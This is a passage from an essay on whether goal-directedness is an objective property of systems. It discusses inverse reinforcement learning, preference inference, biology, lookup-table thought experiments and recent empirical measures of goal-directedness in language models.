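The claim about goals is based on a result from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, an observer tries to work out from some behaviour which reward function it serves. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible.

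A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set. As with the impossible goals that McGregor and colleagues considered, no other behaviour would earn the system more, so the rock, the broken thermostat and Kasparov all count as optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

The zero reward is fairly easy to exclude, though, if the observer assumes that the system picks better options more often than worse ones. A system that gets zero whatever it does should then choose at random, and Kasparov doesn't choose his moves at random. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed relies on this assumption, so the hypothesis that a system is indifferent to everything always scores zero.

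Other rewards survive this assumption. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for reaching the station. Now suppose the driver also gets 5 points for entering the market square and loses 5 for leaving it. Every route to the station earns the same total as before, so the driver has no reason to change any turn, and an observer can't tell whether the square matters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result. Give each situation any number Φ, and let γ be the factor by which a reward shrinks if it comes one step later. Then

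new reward = old reward + Φ(present situation) − γ × expected Φ(next situation)

produces exactly the same behaviour as the old reward. (In the driver's case Φ is −5 for the square and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1.) More data of the same kind doesn't help, even if the observer knows how the surroundings respond to every action.

An experiment can help distinguish between possible goals. If someone closes the station, a driver who gets points for entering the square will go there and stop, while a driver who cares only about the station has no reason to leave home. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which such experiments can in principle identify a goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the system must pursue its goal perfectly in all of them. Under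 these assumptions, experiments can determine the system's reward, apart from the harmless choice of scale and zero point, even though behaviour in a single environment never does.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the goal

The problem is much worse for people, because they aren't ideal maximisers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who doesn't know the planner can fit any reward to any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner. Watching the person in more environments needn't help, because even an observer who knew everything the person would ever do would still have to choose between combinations of reward and planner.

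Preferring the simplest pair of reward and planner does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and show that this favours pairs that nobody would accept. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Anna does is a million bits long. One could say that Anna wants nothing and just follows that program, or that at each moment she wants to take exactly the action the program outputs, and always does what she wants. Either description adds only a few bits to the million. No other pair can be much shorter, because running any correct planner on its reward reproduces Anna's behaviour, and any program that does this is at least a million bits long.

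A realistic account of Anna is probably longer, because it also has to identify which of her actions were mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods based on irrelevant information, the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of what those people wanted would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support.

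They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Someone could say that Kasparov wants to lose but plans so badly that he always picks the move he should most avoid. This predicts the same moves as saying that he wants to win and plans well, and takes only a few more bits to state. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen account is very short.

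Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. But people don't always agree. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

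This problem affects the spectator in the chess argument less than it seems to. She can't say that Kasparov wants to make exactly the moves he makes, because she doesn't know what they will be. Her ignorance rules out accounts that merely copy his behaviour and leaves the short ones that let her predict the result. One of these is that he wants to lose and plans perversely. It also implies that he will win, so she can predict the outcome correctly without knowing which account is true. This suits the relational view but is awkward for anyone who holds the system view and hopes to learn a system's goal from its behaviour alone.

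### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by testing MacDermott and colleagues' measure on difficult cases, most of which are variations on the mouse looking for cheese.

In the simplest of these cases, there is no cheese. No route is better than any other, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They accept that the measure gives every mouse a score of zero here, but object that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak. On an exam with no questions, every student gets the highest possible mark, and the remedy is to add some questions. A hungry mouse searching an empty grid does have a goal that the score misses, but an observer could detect it by including days when there is cheese.

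Replacing the mouse with a stone changes little, because the stone can't move and optimal and random behaviour again look the same. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the measure may already deal with this, since MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect.

They are less sure about a mouse that will fall into a black hole whether it goes left or right. The mouse's choice is arguably one of the causes of where it ends up, so the proof may not apply. But the definition still gives a score of zero. Both directions are worth the same, so an imaginary mouse that wants to reach the black hole would choose between them at random, however competent it was, and the goal predicts no better than chance. The score could rise above zero if the observer also included in the goal *how* the mouse arrives, say from the left, because the mouse can affect that.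 The case therefore doesn't defeat the measure, but it does show that the goal needs to be stated more clearly.

Two mice are harder to analyse than one because they move at the same time and each takes account of what the other does. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, and the usual method of calculating probabilities no longer works. If the mice are competing, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. Game theory can handle this by dividing the problem into smaller games, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

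An observer could still score one mouse by treating the other's habits as part of the surroundings, but only until the other mouse changes its habits in response. The measure compares the real mouse with imaginary ones of varying competence, and the other mouse might have behaved differently against each of them. Better wording won't remove this limit. But there may still be a score to calculate even if the calculation takes too long, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn that absence of measurement "isn't evidence of absence". Kasparov and Mr. G also compete for one prize, and spectators predict the winner without solving the game.

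The most serious difficulty is deciding how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it want the cheese if it could only eat it later? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? An experimenter can test any of these distinctions, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there are always further distinctions to test.

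The choice can change the score completely. The mouse that always goes left scores zero for wanting cheese but one bit, the maximum, for wanting to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues concede that if the observer allows goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, so they exclude such goals. The problem doesn't invalidate the measure, but it does mean that calling the mouse goal-directed is incomplete unless the describer specifies the goal.

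Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and watch for features of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence. This avoids guessing at a hidden goal, but the describer still has to choose what counts as persistence.

### Does needing a frame make the answer arbitrary?

If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, she is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it is not a matter of taste, because there is only one right answer for each frame. Some measurements need a frame but give the same result in every frame. Light in a vacuum, for example, has the same speed for the passenger as for someone standing beside the track.

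The comparison helps the relational view, but physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for goals. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of standard "arbitrary", which nobody would need to say about the choice between the carriage and the track. Yet they suggest that people might select frames for their power to predict or explain, and if so, evidence would favour some frames over others. jbkjr combines the two ideas, writing that no observer-independent fact makes a system an agent, but that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer.

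Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on that essay, replied that there is no observer-independent fact about whether *any* X is Y. If he is right, we learn little about goals in particular from frame-dependence. Two of the four choices fit his view, since stating the temperature of a room also requires deciding where the room ends and which measurements to include, and physicists still don't doubt that rooms have temperatures. Goals are unusual because different rewards, paired with different planners, can produce the same behaviour, so two people who agree on the boundary, the variables and every movement a system makes can still disagree about what it wants.

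An observer can at least state the frame, as maps do when they give heights above sea level. MacDermott and colleagues do this by naming the variables they score. An observer could still pick the frame that gives the answer they want, so it would help to fix the frame before collecting the data, or to report results for several frames.

In the discussion of jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment at the time, also pointed out that arguments about danger from AI concern what systems will do in situations nobody has yet observed. If "it has a goal" means only that goal-based prediction works, one still has to explain why such prediction would keep working in those situations. jbkjr agreed that this takes extra assumptions about how the system works inside.

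### Do organisms set their own standards?

Biologists have had a version of this dispute about living things. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. A cell's molecules produce its membrane, and the membrane holds those molecules together. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy* (1980), they argued that purpose belongs to how people describe and explain living systems, and is not needed to understand how those systems are organised.

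Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) reject the idea that purpose in organisms is "a bias added by the observer", an idea they trace to Immanuel Kant. On their reading, Kant thought that human beings can't understand an organism as pure mechanism and so have to judge it in terms of purposes. He attributed this to the limits of the human intellect and didn't claim that mechanism was the underlying reality. Kant therefore held a position close to the observer view two centuries before the chess argument.

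Weber and Varela answer that an organism has purposes of its own because it has to keep producing itself. A bacterium that stops replacing its parts falls apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whoever observes it. If this is right, the organism itself determines what Abel and colleagues leave the describer to choose. Its membrane marks the boundary, its metabolism drives its actions, and its survival supplies the standard. The four conditions may have come from this line of thought, since Di Paolo helped to write the 2009 definition and a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society lists him among those who took up the autopoietic tradition.

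The answer covers only some goals. Beating Mr. G does not help keep Kasparov's cells alive, and a salmon that swims upriver to spawn may die as a result. It also isn't obvious why continuing to exist should be a norm for a bacterium but not for a candle flame, which also sustains itself by melting the wax it burns. Weber and Varela appeal partly to everyone's sense of striving to go on living, but human experience is weak evidence about bacteria.

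Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for a criterion inside the system that doesn't rely on experience. They require a loop in which the system compresses the details of its own state into a few summary variables, and those variables then constrain what the details do next. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, responds to rising temperature by turning down its respiration genes before oxygen runs short. The system must also generate these constraints itself rather than get them from a designer.

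A rolling stone has neither half of the loop, since it doesn't compress or constrain anything. The governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms close the valve as the engine speeds up, constrains the engine but compresses nothing. Horibe and Suzuki think that large language models have both halves but fail the requirement about design, because people chose what to train them for. A bacterium meets the requirements and has "minimal agency", while humans are at the top of the scale.

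The requirement about design matters most, and it is hard to apply. If chemists built a working copy of a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would do everything the original does, but it would have a designer. Horibe and Suzuki point out that when experimenters reversed the link between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved to lose the response. But evolution changes a lineage over many generations, and no single bacterium revised its own constraints. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats and their designers.

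The observer still has some role in Horibe and Suzuki's account. They say that agency appears as a lasting gap between how a system works and any fixed model an observer makes of it, and the size of that gap depends partly on how good the observer's models are. They reply that the gap is a difference in organisation, which would remain even if someone had a perfect model. But they admit that the available measures for detecting the loop are still external evaluations.

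## Can looking inside a system settle whether it has a goal?

An engineer can read every number inside an AI system, but nobody can inspect a bacterium that completely. This access helps to find goals only if having a goal depends on what happens inside a system, and not just on what it does. Inner workings and behaviour normally go together, so philosophers have imagined machines that have one without the other.

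### A talking table and a body without a brain

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's conversation as well as a person. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation and keep those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be too long. If the judge types 30 messages, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, the list has to cover 10^90 sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

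Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could match in everything they do and would do and still differ in intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its use of language, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

Block was writing about intelligence, but chess has a small working version of his machine that is relevant to goals. Computers have calculated the results of perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer and stored them in tables. A program can play such a position by checking where each legal move leads and choosing one that the table lists as winning. Someone watching it beat Kasparov from a winning position can foresee the checkmate but not the moves, just as if a champion were playing.

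The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain. A radio in its skull sends sensory input to a computer on Mars, which looks up what a typical person with that history would do and sends back commands for the muscles. Stich used a similar example to object to Dennett.

The observer view can account for both cases. The body's neighbours can predict it only by considering what it wants, so they have good reason to talk about its goals. A technician on Mars who can look up its next movement has much less reason to do so.

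On the relational view, goal-based prediction works as well for the neighbours as it would with an ordinary person, and that is an objective fact about the body. But the view also covers situations nobody has tried. Goal-based predictions would fail for Block's machine in the sixty-first minute and for the chess table with an eighth piece, because neither has an entry for those cases.

People who hold the system view disagree about whether the chess lookup table has a goal. If a goal is a disposition to reach an end by varied routes, as Tugby suggests, the table has one within its range. If desires are inner states that cause behaviour, as Stich thinks, it probably doesn't. Attributing the goal to the body and the Martian computer together doesn't solve the problem, because the computer is itself a lookup table and the same question arises about it.

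### Is a goal only a matter of behaviour?

Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, has argued that goal-directedness is behavioural, not structural. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) extends Dennett's position in the same direction. On their reading, what happens inside a system doesn't matter "as long as the intentional stance works well enough".

Shimi argues that two systems with the same behaviour should count as equally goal-directed, because people who worry about goals in AI are worried about what the systems will do. He takes up a commenter's example of anger and supposes that he wants to know whether someone is about to punch him. Knowing whether the person is angry would help, since anger makes a punch more likely. But if someone pretending to be angry would act the same way in every situation, telling real anger from pretended anger wouldn't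 help him predict the punch.

Shimi uses "the same behaviour" to mean behaviour in all possible situations, which nobody could observe or store. He therefore concedes that looking inside a system is in practice the only way to learn how goal-directed it is. His view reverses Okasha's answer to Nagel, because he holds that behaviour makes a system goal-directed and that people find this out by examining its inner workings.

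One objection was that goal-directedness isn't meant to determine a system's safety on its own. After reconsidering the anger example, Shimi agreed that his argument probably fails, but he kept his conclusion about systems with the same behaviour. A commenter then doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think differently, except with an infinite table. The commenter added that two objects of different lengths can look equally long if they move close enough to the speed of light, but a rocket engineer doesn't need a concept of length that allows for this.

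The same commenter pointed out that someone who only watched the games would find it difficult to distinguish the full AlphaGo program, which searches ahead, from one of its networks playing alone. Knowing which one searches would still help predict what each will do in positions nobody has seen.

*Behavior versus structure* argues that structure matters mainly because a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas one built like an agent will. Using structure this way requires knowing which structures count, and search alone isn't enough. In a passage that Shimi and colleagues quote, Rohin Shah gives the example of a system that searches through its possible actions for one that begins with the letter A. He adds that many humans are goal-directed although they have no goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions.

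### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He didn't think a giant lookup table was a direct counterexample, because perhaps nobody could fill in such a table without using an agent. He therefore allowed the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

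The chess tables fit this well. Their makers worked backwards from every possible checkmate, so the search took place years before the game. A commenter suggested that for the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, the search had happened among its ancestors. Garrabrant was happy to include evolution. But the further we look beyond the wasp for the source of its behaviour, the less we learn about the wasp itself. The same is true of the thermostat, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent only together with its designers.

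Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks instead under which conditions the behaviour implies the structure. Alfred Harwood worked out a simple condition in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A program that calculates its answers stays the same length however many questions it gets, but a table needs an entry for every question and every answer. If *N* questions and their answers are all different, even a perfectly compressed table takes at least

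2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits.

A table of answers to 502 questions needs about 10,011 bits, so someone who knows that a program is only 10,000 bits long and answers all 502 correctly can rule out a table.

This rules out one structure but gives little evidence about which of the others is present. A commenter noted that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that which calculation a program performs usually matters more. They also thought that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing a table. Harwood replied that two AI systems could do equally well in training, one by calculating and one by lookup, and then differ on inputs that the table doesn't cover.

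Garrabrant had hoped for something like the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that such a controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which could be the same for every state. They prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals on request.

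The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose an experimenter can give instructions to the mouse on the icy floor, which slips on one step in four. The experimenter tells it to take 100 steps and gives it a choice of two goals, to slip at most *r* times or to slip more than *r* times. The mouse's first action has to show which goal it is pursuing. A competent mouse will choose "more" if *r* is 10 and "at most" if *r* is 40, switching at around 25. An experimenter who has never seen the mouse slip can therefore work out how slippery the floor is from the switching point.

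Let *p* be the true probability of some result of an action, and *n* the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle. Let δ be its shortfall, so that δ = 0.5 means it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that someone can recover *p* from the agent's choices with

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one with δ = 0.5. With *n* = 10,001, the limit for the agent with δ = 0.5 falls below 0.01. An agent that achieves distant goals even half as well as possible must therefore carry accurate information about its surroundings, but an agent that pursues only immediate results need not carry any information about them that an observer could recover from its choices.

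The researchers also trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the average error still shrank as the agent learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half.

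These theorems concern policies, so they apply equally to a table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems can't show that an agent uses its information to plan. They also don't help someone who wants to find out what a system's goal is, because Richens and colleagues infer the system's model of the world from its behaviour and a known goal. Planning uses a goal and a model to choose behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour and a model to infer the goal.

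### Can a language model do it, and does it try?

The chess spectator expects Kasparov to win because he wants to and because he is able to. Most measures of goal-directedness combine the two, so a weak player who tries hard can get a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result).

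On this measure, Mr. G can score 1 while losing every game to Kasparov, as long as he plays as well as he can.

The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of around 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17.4 and the model's own 16.8, the model's score would be its gain over random divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

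Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score, but most models fell short of it, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach the maximum score.

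The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an "intrinsic" property of a model. This consistency is better evidence for the system view than any single score, because if a score reflected only how one goal happened to fit one task, we would not expect it to carry over to another. However, all the tasks involved the same blocks, and a defender of the relational view would also expect a good way of predicting a model to work on more than one task.

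The experimenters had to assume that the models' goal was the one in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing one of those aims well. Its low score would then show only that the experimenters tested the wrong goal. They also had to assume that the models understood how the smaller tasks fitted together, which the logs mostly confirmed.

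Language models also write down what they are trying to do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines 946 plans that models saved while playing Risk, a board game of conquest. Gemini mentioned the aim of winning the game in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Gemini mentioned it more often as it came closer to victory. Across all the models, turns whose plans mentioned winning gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns.

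GPT-5.1 may have been playing to win even if its plans rarely mentioned winning. A player who is already ahead also has more reason to mention victory and more armies to take territory with. The plans show only how often a model states a goal that the experimenters already knew about.

Another recent test grades "purpose" in levels. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari derived it from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. At level 0 a system has "no goal representation" and only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and at level 2 it keeps to a goal within a single context. Testers judge the level by whether the system keeps to its goal over several turns when someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level describes the inside of a system, but testers judge only behaviour, so Block's machine would do well on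 the test for an hour.

### Comparing a model's moves with its beliefs

A model may also fail because it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to allow for this by decoding what a model believes. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a marked goal square. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction.

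In some grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of the model's bad moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who assumes the model's only goal is the one in the prompt will count these moves as mistakes, but they could equally be evidence of a second goal.

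The researchers then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map, and the model's moves matched these 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many failures came from inaccurate information about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

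However, with only four possible moves, and often two equally good ones, a wrong map will match some wrong moves by luck. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the reconstructed one did. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted more moves than the real grid, but a larger set of maps would fit more moves anyway.

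Another probe tested for plans. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning began, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore contains some information about the route before it makes its first move.

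All this is evidence about beliefs and plans, and the goal still came from the experimenters. The first probe finds the square that the model represents as marked "goal". But a system can represent where something is without seeking it, as a mouse that hates cheese can know where the cheese is. An internal state that works like a thermostat's dial would be evidence for the system view. Changing it would send the system to a different end without changing its representation of the world.

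In a related experiment, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was elsewhere on the grid. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid's description is much like showing it another grid. The experiment therefore didn't find a specific internal setting that controls the model's choices, though the researchers regard it as preliminary.

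### Training a detector

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tries to detect goal-directedness without naming the goal. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a random reward and then finds a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to have produced it. If both methods were equally likely beforehand and a detector gives the second a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

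They tested this on 10,000 small artificial environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in one state for good. Policies that pursue rewards tend to avoid this. The observer has to decide which rewards are possible and how likely each is, but doesn't have to guess the goal. As with Orseau and colleagues' agents and devices, the score shows which of two explanations fits better.

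For language models, Xu and Rivera used a different comparison. They favour *sparse* rewards, which come in only a few situations, because earning them takes foresight. As a rough equivalent, they trained one version of Meta's Llama-2-7B on a single random word or word fragment in each text, and another on all of them. A detector learned to tell the two versions apart from their internal activity. It then correctly ordered models trained on a different set of mathematics problems by how many words or fragments per text they had been trained on (one, ten or all).

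The detector had clearly picked up something real about how the models were trained. Whether this was goal-directedness depends on the researchers' prior assumption that training on fewer fragments makes a model more goal-directed, in the way that sparse rewards might. It isn't obvious that a model trained on one fragment per text is pursuing a goal any more than a model trained on all of them is.

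Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any detector of this kind can work. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different means, so there may be no common sign to detect. A goal also may not be wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse might search for something yellow without any notion of cheese and still have cheese as its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained detectors to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The detectors did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they admit that the detectors may have been unsuitable.

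The second explanation is more likely. A network's weights determine every answer it gives, so if the two tasks require different answers, the weights must contain the information about which task it learned. Reading the weights failed to reveal this information, but anyone could recover it with a test of behaviour, by running each network on a few examples and seeing which task it performs.
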